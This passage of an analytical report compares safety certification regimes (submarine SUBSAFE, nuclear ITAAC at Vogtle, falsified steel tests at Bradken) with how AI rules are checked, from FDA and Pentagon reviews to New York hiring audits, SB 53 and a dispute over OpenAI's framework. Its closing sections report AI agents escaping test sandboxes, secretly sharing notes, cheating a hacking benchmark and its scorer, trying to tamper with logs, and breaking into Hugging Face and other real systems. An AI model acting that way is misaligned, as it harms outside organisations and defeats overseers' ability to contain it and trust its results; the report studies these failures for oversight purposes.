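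In a certification audit, auditors examine a sample of one submarine's records and installed equipment. In a functional audit, they visit a shipyard, contractor or Navy office to check whether its procedures can produce work that can be certified, and they watch some of that work in progress. Once a submarine is in service, inspectors check for wear on a schedule, and anyone who opens a system inside the boundary has to document the work and show that it restored the system to its certified condition. A change like Boeing's expansion of MCAS would be harder to miss under such a rule, because the work itself would require new proof that the system meets its certification.

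Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. Between 1963 and Sullivan's testimony in October 2003, it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and had never received SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 in those 40 years. If the losses were independent, the chance of losing at most one would be about 1 in 40,000, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

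That doesn't show that SUBSAFE was the cause. The earlier period included two world wars and submarines of much older design, and an average over 48 years can't show whether losses were already falling by 1963. Sullivan, whose office set the programme's technical requirements, didn't break down the 16 losses by cause. He said SUBSAFE would probably not have saved Scorpion, because the evidence pointed to a cause outside the programme's scope. By the same reasoning, SUBSAFE can't be credited with preventing losses from fires or faulty weapons. The case for the programme is stronger for individual joints. Thresher sailed with hundreds of joints that were probably bad, and a submarine could not have obtained a SUBSAFE certificate without evidence about its joints.

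The programme has also decayed. In the mid-1980s, after auditors found discrepancies and several components failed, a senior review group found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals instead of requirements. The Navy could not have detected this from its losses, because no certified submarine had sunk. It found out because it had ordered a review in 1984 and set up an independent safety office in 1985, and the Challenger accident then added urgency.

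### Vogtle: 398 criteria before fuel

A company can apply to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, for a combined licence to build and operate a nuclear plant under rules called Part 52. The licence lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the company must perform and the acceptance criteria that the results must meet (together, ITAAC). The company may not load fuel until the NRC finds that every criterion is met. Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia was the first reactor to complete this process. According to the NRC's *10 CFR 52.103(g) Basis Document* (2022), the unit's licence began with 875 criteria, which amendments reduced to 398 by merging some and deleting others.

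Criterion 801 sets minimum distances between cables so that a fire or short circuit in one of a reactor's several independent sets of safety cables does not disable another. *Completion Plan for Uncompleted ITAAC 3.3.00.07d.ll.b*, which the plant's operator, Southern Nuclear, sent to the NRC in 2018, gives the full wording. In one part of the auxiliary building, the trays and conduits carrying safety cables had to be at least 5 feet above or below other cables and 3 feet to the side, or meet one of six smaller limits for particular arrangements. Where both sets of cables ran in enclosed channels, one inch was enough. Anyone can check these limits by measuring, unlike a requirement for "adequate" separation. The company planned to have quality-control inspectors examine the finished work and to keep their reports for the NRC.

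Those inspectors missed many faults. In November and December 2020 the company's staff filed 57 reports of problems with cable separation. In 26 cases, quality control had reviewed a finished installation without noticing the fault. The company investigated and blamed a culture in which people did not follow or enforce standards, according to the NRC's special inspection report, *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021). The NRC later put the total at about 600 discrepancies across 22 systems, many of them outside the area that criterion 801 covers.

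The NRC told the company in a letter that the faults were not an immediate safety concern because the reactor had no fuel, but that the company had to resolve those affecting the criteria before it could load any. The NRC could keep the plant shut without proving that cables an inch too close were dangerous.

On 21 June 2022, about a year after the special inspection began, NRC inspectors found cables at four valves that still did not meet criterion 801. The company moved the cables, according to the NRC's *Vogtle Unit 3 2Q/2022 Performance Summary* (2022). On 29 July the company notified the NRC that it had met all 398 criteria, and on 3 August the NRC (2022) formally found that it had. A Federal Register notice from August, reproduced by Justia (2022), lists criterion 801 among the Unit 3 criteria.

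The NRC (2022) said in its press release that it had "independently verified" the plant, but for most criteria this was only partly true. Staff reviewed a notice from the company for every criterion. According to the NRC, these reviews did not independently check whether the company had done the work properly. Inspectors were responsible for that, and they targeted about 37% of the criteria. For the other 250 or so, the finding relied mainly on the company's description and on the confidence inspectors had gained in its methods elsewhere on the site. The NRC picked the criteria where it expected inspections to give the most assurance, which is a sensible way to look for serious flaws but can't show how many of the other notices were wrong.

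Some notices were wrong. In April 2022 the company reported that it had met criterion 198, then discovered a carbon steel plate in a zone where the criterion did not allow one. It withdrew another notice after inspectors found that the company had not yet resolved deviations in the concrete wall of the reactor's shield building. Staff had also signed off a valve test done with a flowmeter unsuited to the measurement. NRC inspections of Unit 3 produced 121 findings, of which 64 affected a criterion. The NRC rated all 64 as having very low safety significance.

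Critics could use that rating to argue that the process delays plants over trivial problems, and Plant Vogtle was delayed. WABE's *Nuclear Regulators Up Scrutiny Of Plant Vogtle, Citing Issues* reported in 2021 that independent monitors expected Unit 3 to start in June 2022 at the earliest and the project to cost up to $1 billion more than the company admitted. Utility Dive reported that the monitors told Georgia's utility regulator the special inspection could be a "very significant" issue for the project. When the NRC announced its findings that August, ENR's *NRC Cites Vogtle Safety Violations as Georgia Power Projects Construction Delays* reported that the start dates had slipped by several months.

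But the builders had installed the cables wrongly, and any rule that required separation would have meant moving them. The project was also late and expensive for other reasons. Industrial Info Resources (2022) cites an estimated cost of $32 billion to $34 billion for the two new units, and nobody has shown how much of that the criteria added. A fairer complaint is that the process let the company build for years before its own inspectors' failures became obvious. Earlier hold points might have cost less because there would have been fewer cables to move.

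The NRC is now loosening many of its rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of them, and in 2026 the agency proposed a package of 17 measures, according to Power Magazine. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* estimates that the package would save the agency and industry $1.86 billion. Companies could choose a lighter set of quality-assurance rules, and the NRC would in some cases stop overseeing their suppliers. The agency also issued Part 53, a licensing route for any type of reactor that lets designers use risk analysis to set safety requirements. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reported that it was due to take effect 30 days after publication on 3 April.

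The Atomic Energy Act requires a finding that a combined licence's criteria are met, so the NRC cannot abolish that step by changing its own rules. It can, however, change how much evidence supports the finding. At Vogtle, the NRC accepted most notices partly because it had inspected the company's quality controls and some of its suppliers. If it inspects less of either, the same finding will give less assurance that the criteria are met, unless something else replaces those inspections.

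### Bradken: the altered test cards

A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, made steel castings that went to Electric Boat and Newport News Shipbuilding for Navy submarine hulls, Johnson (2020) reports in *Feds*. The Navy required the steel to be strong and tough enough to survive events such as a collision, and the foundry's laboratory tested it. From the mid-1980s, the laboratory's metallurgist, Elaine Thomas, changed results when the steel failed. One of the tests measured resistance to cracking in extreme cold, according to The Maritime Executive's *Metallurgist Sentenced to 2.5 Years for Faking Submarine Steel Tests*.

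The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports falsified results for more than 240 batches of steel over 32 years, about half the castings the foundry made for the Navy, which were destined for 30 submarines. Each batch had a record with a result and a signature. SUBSAFE's auditors would presumably have had reason to look at such records, since hull castings help to keep water out. But an auditor who compared a falsified card with the Navy's standard would have found that the steel passed. When Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Navy had never lost a certified submarine, the fraud had been going on for well over a decade. The absence of losses could not reveal it, because weak steel might make no difference until a submarine hit something.

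The fraud came to light in May 2017, when another laboratory employee noticed altered test cards and other discrepancies, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). Bradken, which had bought the foundry in 2008, told the Navy about the discrepancies but then suggested that they were not the result of fraud. The company later admitted that this suggestion had hindered the Navy's investigation. Prosecutors found no evidence that its managers had known about the fraud before 2017.

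Repeating a few tests would probably have caught the fraud much sooner. If half the castings had false results and the Navy had re-tested metal from five chosen at random, it would have had a 97% chance of including at least one casting with a false result. The engineers in Gujarat checked pollution auditors' work in a similar way, by re-measuring pollution from chimneys.

Thomas pleaded guilty and received 30 months in prison. The judge called it "a crime of pride and ego" and said she had thought she knew better than the people who set the standards. Bradken paid $10.9 million in a civil settlement. The company also agreed to install a laboratory records system with controls against fraud. Working out which parts were affected and how much danger they posed to the submarines had cost the Navy almost $14 million by early 2022, and its engineers had put in 50,000 hours. It kept the submarines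 in service and monitors some of the castings. The Department of Energy's *Falsified Test Results for Components that have Potential Safety Implications* (2022) told the department's own sites to look for Bradken parts, almost five years after the employee noticed the cards.

### What the two programmes share, and the price

SUBSAFE and the reactor criteria both define the constraints before anyone knows the results, and both treat missing evidence as a reason to stop. The person under pressure to finish cannot give the final approval alone. Both also cover changes made after a check. The NRC requires a new notice if later work or information undermines an earlier one, as happened for three criteria at Vogtle Unit 3. SUBSAFE keeps its requirements in force for the submarine's whole life, whereas the reactor criteria lapse once the NRC has made its finding, and other operating rules then take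 over.

These programmes also share a weakness, which is that the approver reads far more records than it checks against the hardware. Sampling is good at catching careless mistakes because they tend to be scattered around a site, as the misplaced cables were. It catches fraud only if the sampler repeats the measurement, which can mean cutting up good steel or paying a second crew to redo a test.

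Such programmes suit products that are few, slow to build and catastrophic when they fail, with measurable constraints. A similar hold point could apply before the release of an AI model, although its constraints are harder to measure than the gap between two cables. The Navy has struggled to find enough people to review the evidence even for submarines. From 1998 the command that certifies submarines hired more than 1,000 engineers, for a net gain of only 300. Sullivan told Congress that, with further cuts under way, he was concerned about whether the command could keep overseeing submarine construction and maintenance properly.

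## Studies of whether AI rules are followed and checked

Few AI rules have a hold point like the one before a submarine's sea trials. The organisation that wants to use or sell an AI system usually decides whether the system complies, and often whether the rule applies to it. The second decision makes compliance hard to study, because a researcher can show that an organisation broke a rule only if she knows the rule covered its system. Otherwise, a missing test report may mean that nobody ran the test, that the organisation kept the result private, or that it never had to run the test.

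### Medical devices

The FDA is the main exception, because a company needs its permission before selling an AI-enabled medical device. The agency has authorised more than 1,000 of them, such as software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Most went through the 510(k) process, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The constraint is therefore relative to the older device, which the new one must roughly match in safety and effectiveness. FDA staff review the manufacturer's evidence but usually don't require a new clinical trial, so the manufacturer may have tested the software only on stored scans.

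In 2025 Daniel Windecker and colleagues read the public summaries of 903 of these devices. About 56% of the summaries reported a study of clinical performance, and only about 2% of those studies were randomised trials. Another 24% stated that there had been no such study, which is evidence that the requirement is undemanding. The remaining 20% left it unclear, which shows only that the public cannot tell what the FDA saw. None of this shows that a manufacturer broke a rule, because a device can lawfully go on sale without a clinical study and the FDA may have seen evidence that the summary omits.

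Branden Lee and colleagues studied recalls in the same year and found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices, in 182 separate recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the FDA's decision, roughly twice the share for all 510(k) devices. Part of that gap is probably because AI devices are newer, so many of their later recalls haven't happened yet. Recalls were also more common among devices with no reported clinical validation. But publicly traded companies accounted for more than 90% of recalls and only about half of the devices, and a large company has more customers who might notice a fault. The study gives a good reason to ask for clinical testing, but it can't show how many recalls that testing would have prevented.

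AI software also changes after approval more often than most devices do. Under final FDA guidance issued in December 2024, manufacturers can submit a plan that lists the changes they expect to make and how they will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This is better than what happened with Boeing's MCAS, because the regulator sees the kind of change in advance. The FDA still relies on the manufacturer to run the tests and to judge honestly whether a change falls within the plan.

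### Autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to undergo realistic testing and to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and senior officials must approve it again before it enters service. Some types are exempt from this review, including human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

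"Appropriate" is as hard to verify as "adequate", a word NASA tells its engineers to avoid. Two reviewers could watch the same trial and disagree about whether an operator who had four seconds to cancel a strike exercised enough judgement.

The Pentagon does not publish the results of these reviews, so outsiders can't count the approvals, refusals or waivers. In December 2024 Congress required the Pentagon to report yearly until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved, including any that received a waiver. The reports may let members of Congress study compliance. Nobody has published such a study, but that isn't evidence that the Pentagon breaks its own rules.

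The department has meanwhile reduced its capacity to check. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing from 94 staff to 46, arguing that it duplicated the armed services' work. The office tells Congress whether the tests of major weapons were adequate, though it does not grant approvals under Directive 3000.09. In January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy created a board with the power to waive requirements not set by statute, and it listed testing and certification among the barriers to remove. The directive is department policy, so the department's leaders can end the reviews it requires.

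### Federal agencies and "high-impact" AI

Civilian agencies must follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB). Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, give people a way to appeal.

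All of this is first-party checking, as standards bodies define it. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, but the memorandum gives the reviewer no power to stop the system. If an agency can't examine a vendor's model, it may send test data for the vendor to run on the model and get the results back. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the guidance did not clearly explain how agencies should evaluate and audit systems that process sensitive information.

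Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, and OMB told them to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. FedScoop then asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include help with reading colonoscopies. It withdrew or retired four others.

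Some agencies' own records showed unmet requirements or contradicted their public statements. NASA said its single high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete and the monitoring as still in development. The Environmental Protection Agency listed a deployed high-impact use that had not yet met every requirement. These cases come close to findings of violation, because the agencies had accepted that the rule applied. The departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no updated inventory and did not reply. They had given the public no information about whether they complied, although failing to publish may break a separate reporting duty.

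A completed field is also weak evidence of compliance, because it records only what the agency says it did, much like the hospital records that showed perfect use of the surgical checklist. FedScoop compared statements with inventories, and nobody has repeated the agencies' tests or watched an appeal. Even an agency that filled in every field could therefore comply much less often than it reports.

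An agency can also avoid the requirements by deciding that a system is not high-impact. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, but an official can rebut the presumption in writing. The share of uses labeled high-impact varies widely, according to figures in FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*

| Agency | AI uses labelled high-impact in the 2025 inventory |
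|---|---|
| NASA | 1 of 425 |
| Health and Human Services | 2 of nearly 450 |
| Homeland Security | 23% |
| Justice | 36% |
| Veterans Affairs | 59% |

Some of this variation is reasonable, because Veterans Affairs treats patients directly and much of NASA's AI probably never affects a decision about a person. The figure for Health and Human Services is harder to explain, because effects on human health are one of the grounds for the label. The department also removed the label from the uses that had it a year earlier, including one that analyses data about the parents and guardians of children separated from their families. FedScoop notes that the public information does not show whether the department misclassified anything.

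After the deadline, the Department of Energy reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system. These changes may well be correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails is rarely the main basis for a decision about a person's rights. But for an agency facing a deadline, deciding that the checks were never needed is less work than doing them. Unless the agency explains the change, a reader can't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding the checks.

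The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not always explain its risk classifications. In January 2026 it reported more than 200 AI uses and appeared to rely heavily on the "determined not high-impact" category, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. It posted its update in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department's border agency downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the risk-management entries it had already completed. The department did give a reason that outsiders can dispute for a visa database with facial recognition. It said the tool works as a search function and its output does not decide anything.

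Reviewers of DHS records disagree partly because they asked different questions. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), GAO found in February that the January inventory contained the required information. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards of transparency. An inventory can be complete without including how often a face-matching app identifies the wrong person.

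### Who can waive the rules

An agency's chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice for a particular system if following it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct the agency's work. The officer must put the reasons in writing, renew the waiver every year, report it to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) within 30 days and publish a summary. As written, this is a better system than NASA's before Challenger, where the waivers never reached the officials who approved the launch. Its weakness is that the officer who decides when to lift the limits on AI also promotes it. OMB says the chief AI officer exists to "champion their agency's AI goals". The Navy's submarine programme deliberately gives those two jobs to different people.

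Agencies have hardly used their waiver power so far. FedScoop found one active waiver, at the Department of Energy, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory for lessons learned. The waiver excused the tool from independent review, although the department had classed the tool as not high-impact and so would not have needed a waiver. The low number doesn't necessarily mean strict compliance, because an agency doesn't need a waiver for a system it has reclassified as not high-impact.

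DHS has since given its chief AI officer a broader power. Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, the officer can waive any of the directive's requirements, including the ban on using AI for improper large-scale surveillance. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objects that such a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. The directive says that a waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so a waiver of one of M-25-21's minimum practices should still need yearly renewal and a report to the budget office. These requirements may not apply to waivers of the department's own prohibitions, which go beyond the minimum practices. Nobody has shown that the officer has used the new power.

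### Hiring tools in New York City

Federal hiring raises the same problem of scope. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for federal agencies, advised that AI tools that help evaluate applicants are probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). If an agency decides that a use is still high-impact, OPM says the agency must either follow the minimum practices or ask for a waiver.

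The most closely studied rule for private employers is New York City's Local Law 144. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that the law forbids an employer to use an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The department has enforced the law since July 2023. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The employer hires an independent auditor, and the city does not review the audit before the employer starts using the tool.

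The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US employment lawyers traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply. The law requires someone to measure the bias but leaves it to applicants or other regulators to act on the result.

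For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices required by the law on automated hiring tools. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. According to the study, the 95% of employers without a visible audit did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. It can therefore cover one employer and not another that uses the same software, depending on how their recruiters treat the score. An employer with no visible audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may have hidden the audit on an obscure page. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how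 many others are breaking the law.

The 18 audits show little about what share of employers complied, because only those that used a tool the law covers had to publish one. If one in ten of the 391 employers used such a tool, about 39 had to publish an audit, and 46% of them did. If half used one, only 9% of those required to publish did. No reliable survey shows which percentage is closer, and both assume that the students found every published audit.

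The audits that employers did publish may also be unrepresentative. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8. This could mean hiring tools are mostly fair, but an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to keep it private. The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 for a repeat violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation (New York City, 2021). *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer with a bad result might therefore sensibly prefer to risk the fine.

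In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the independence of the companies' auditors and the data behind the results. If all 17 are real and include the one the city found, the city missed 16. The pollution auditors in Gujarat similarly passed most of the plants that broke the limit. But potential violations are less certain than the repeat chimney readings in Gujarat, and some companies may account for several of the 17.

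The 32 companies in the review had all published something, so it left out employers that should have published an audit and didn't, who are probably the worse offenders. The city relied mainly on complaints to find such employers. When the state's auditors phoned the city's helpline to complain about a hiring tool, 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer instead.

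The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. A low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance if most callers are misdirected, and applicants may never learn that software scored them. The department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to investigate all the potential violations, to search for others before anyone complains, or to study why complaints are so rare. Unless it reconsiders, most of the 17 potential violations will remain unresolved, and the number of employers ignoring the law will remain unknown.

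### Laws for the largest models

The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring tools and systems that decide who gets credit or benefits as "high-risk". Providers of most high-risk systems will assess their own products against the Act's requirements and sign a declaration that they comply. An outside assessor, called a notified body, will have to assess certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so researchers cannot study compliance yet.

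The Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models began earlier, in August 2025. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can request information and impose fines. An accompanying code of practice asks companies that sign it to bring in independent evaluators, unless they have already shown a similar model to be safe or cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company first decides whether either exception applies, but the Commission can challenge that decision.

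California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Companies may not make misleading statements about their compliance. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to approve a model before release, though the state can punish a company afterwards for breaking its promises.

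New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An annual audit can find that a company skipped a test, but the company may already have released the model by then. At the federal level, outside checking is voluntary. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to let the US government review its models before release under an executive order that does not require it to (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). In September six technology companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

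### Scoring companies against their promises

Researchers have tried to check from the outside whether AI companies keep their commitments. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

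The 11 companies that scored zero gave the public no evidence of keeping the promise. They may still have protected their models, because the researchers scored only what companies had disclosed, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. The scores are still useful, because customers have little reason to trust a promise that nobody can check. But a ranking of this kind rewards disclosure, so a company with mediocre security that publishes a lot can rank above one with excellent security that publishes nothing.

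Other studies grade the frameworks themselves. Lily Stelling and colleagues compared twelve frameworks with standard risk management in other industries and gave them between 8% and 35% of the available marks. The scores measure how adequate the frameworks are, and a company could fully follow a poor one. Homewood and colleagues note that OpenAI and Meta define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released, so one company's release can loosen another's framework.

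### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The most detailed public dispute over a framework began on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, meaning it might help someone do serious damage through hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework forbids releasing a high-rated model until the company has safeguards in place against those risks.

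OpenAI added safeguards against misuse, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced features. The dispute is about a second set, which guards against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without this second set. The group argued that the release broke a California law, SB 53, which makes a company's framework binding.

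According to Nolan, OpenAI conceded in its reply that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said the second set of safeguards was necessary only for a model that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests and that internal experts had agreed. It also said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

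The allegation therefore depends first on what the framework meant on the day of release. OpenAI published its interpretation in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argues that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This is a strong point even if OpenAI's reading is right, because a company that interprets a limit after finishing a product may choose the interpretation that allows the release, a freedom NASA's managers also had with the O-rings.

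If OpenAI's reading is correct, the next question is whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure this and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks without help. Neither side has published evidence that settles the question.

OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "high" level for cybersecurity, but applied that rating as a precaution. It also had no definitive measure of autonomy, yet concluded that the extra safeguards were unnecessary. Applying the same precaution to autonomy would have required them. OpenAI could answer that its tests gave real evidence of low autonomy, while the evidence on hacking was close to the "high" threshold. An outsider would need the test results to judge that answer.

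The violation is still only alleged. To establish it, somebody with authority would have to decide what the framework meant, what the model could do and which safeguards were running. In February the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, Nolan reported. The critics are not neutral, since they campaign for stricter rules. The Midas Project says in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that it has found a consistent pattern of companies dropping commitments that conflict with a release. The group searched specifically for such cases, so its list shows that they occur but not how often.

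SB 53 could also encourage companies to make vaguer safety commitments. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, says the law requires companies to do little more than choose a safety plan and be honest about it. If vague promises are harder to break than precise ones, a company's lawyers have a reason to replace a measurable limit with a word like "appropriate". The law would then lead to fewer violations but weaker constraints. Regulators could counter this by demanding specific commitments, and Ziosi lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still has to make.

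The same safeguards came into question again in July, after OpenAI's models attacked another company's systems during a test. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards for models it runs internally at large scale. Models used internally may never be released publicly, so outsiders have even less to check.

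## AI incidents and experiments in which assumed safeguards failed

When developers test how well a model can hack, they usually switch off the safeguards that would make a released model refuse, because these would hide its real ability. They rely on the test environment for isolation, the safety constraint that nothing the model does in the test may reach the outside world. When they later use the test results to decide whether to release the model, they rely on another constraint, that the model will behave in use much as it did in the test. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered that their models had reached the internet from environments the companies had believed were sealed. Their researchers also found reasons to doubt that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use.

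### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. These agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and searched for them there. They ran their own code on Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards did the rest.

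OpenAI had assumed that each agent was confined to a "sandbox", a computing environment cut off from the internet and from the company's other systems. Many tasks required extra software, so the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied it. OpenAI's description of this environment explains what each control was intended to do but mentions no test of whether it worked. Its staff and monitoring tools had detected several signs that the isolation was failing.

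| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or monitoring found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents leaving each other messages on the shared service and reaching the internet | Agents gained administrator access to the service on 26 June |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken control of the shared service | OpenAI took it offline, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
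| 19 July | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The decision to resume the tests on 7 July was in effect an approval. OpenAI knew by then that agents had taken over part of its infrastructure, and it had repaired the weaknesses it had found. But the repairs did not rule out other weaknesses, and on 8 July the agents regained internet access through a different flaw. To verify the isolation, OpenAI would have needed someone to attack the repaired environment before the tests restarted. Its plans now include regular automated security testing. OpenAI also reports that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the agents' message board or its significance. Similarly, NASA's senior managers knew about the burnt O-rings but not about the waivers.

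Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned an attack on its own infrastructure. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, 12 days after the agents regained internet access and at least 55 days after they first broke through to the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on the earlier signs.

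OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days in total. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) and stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents, all in supposedly separate sandboxes, used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents had developed a general way to cheat on ExploitGym. They then worked for days on tricking the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

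The separation between agents had therefore also failed. This undermined the test, because 1,200 agents that share notes do not provide 1,200 independent trials. An ExploitGym score obtained by cheating would also have been a poor measure of how well a model could do the assigned tasks, although the break-in was strong evidence that it could hack.

OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its released products would have detected this behaviour. That may be true, but the model mainly responsible was never going to be released. A hold point before the first test without safeguards might have prevented the attack, but one before release would have come too late.

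### Anthropic and the open connection

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that began on 23 July. By the next day, the company had found six runs in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In one case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

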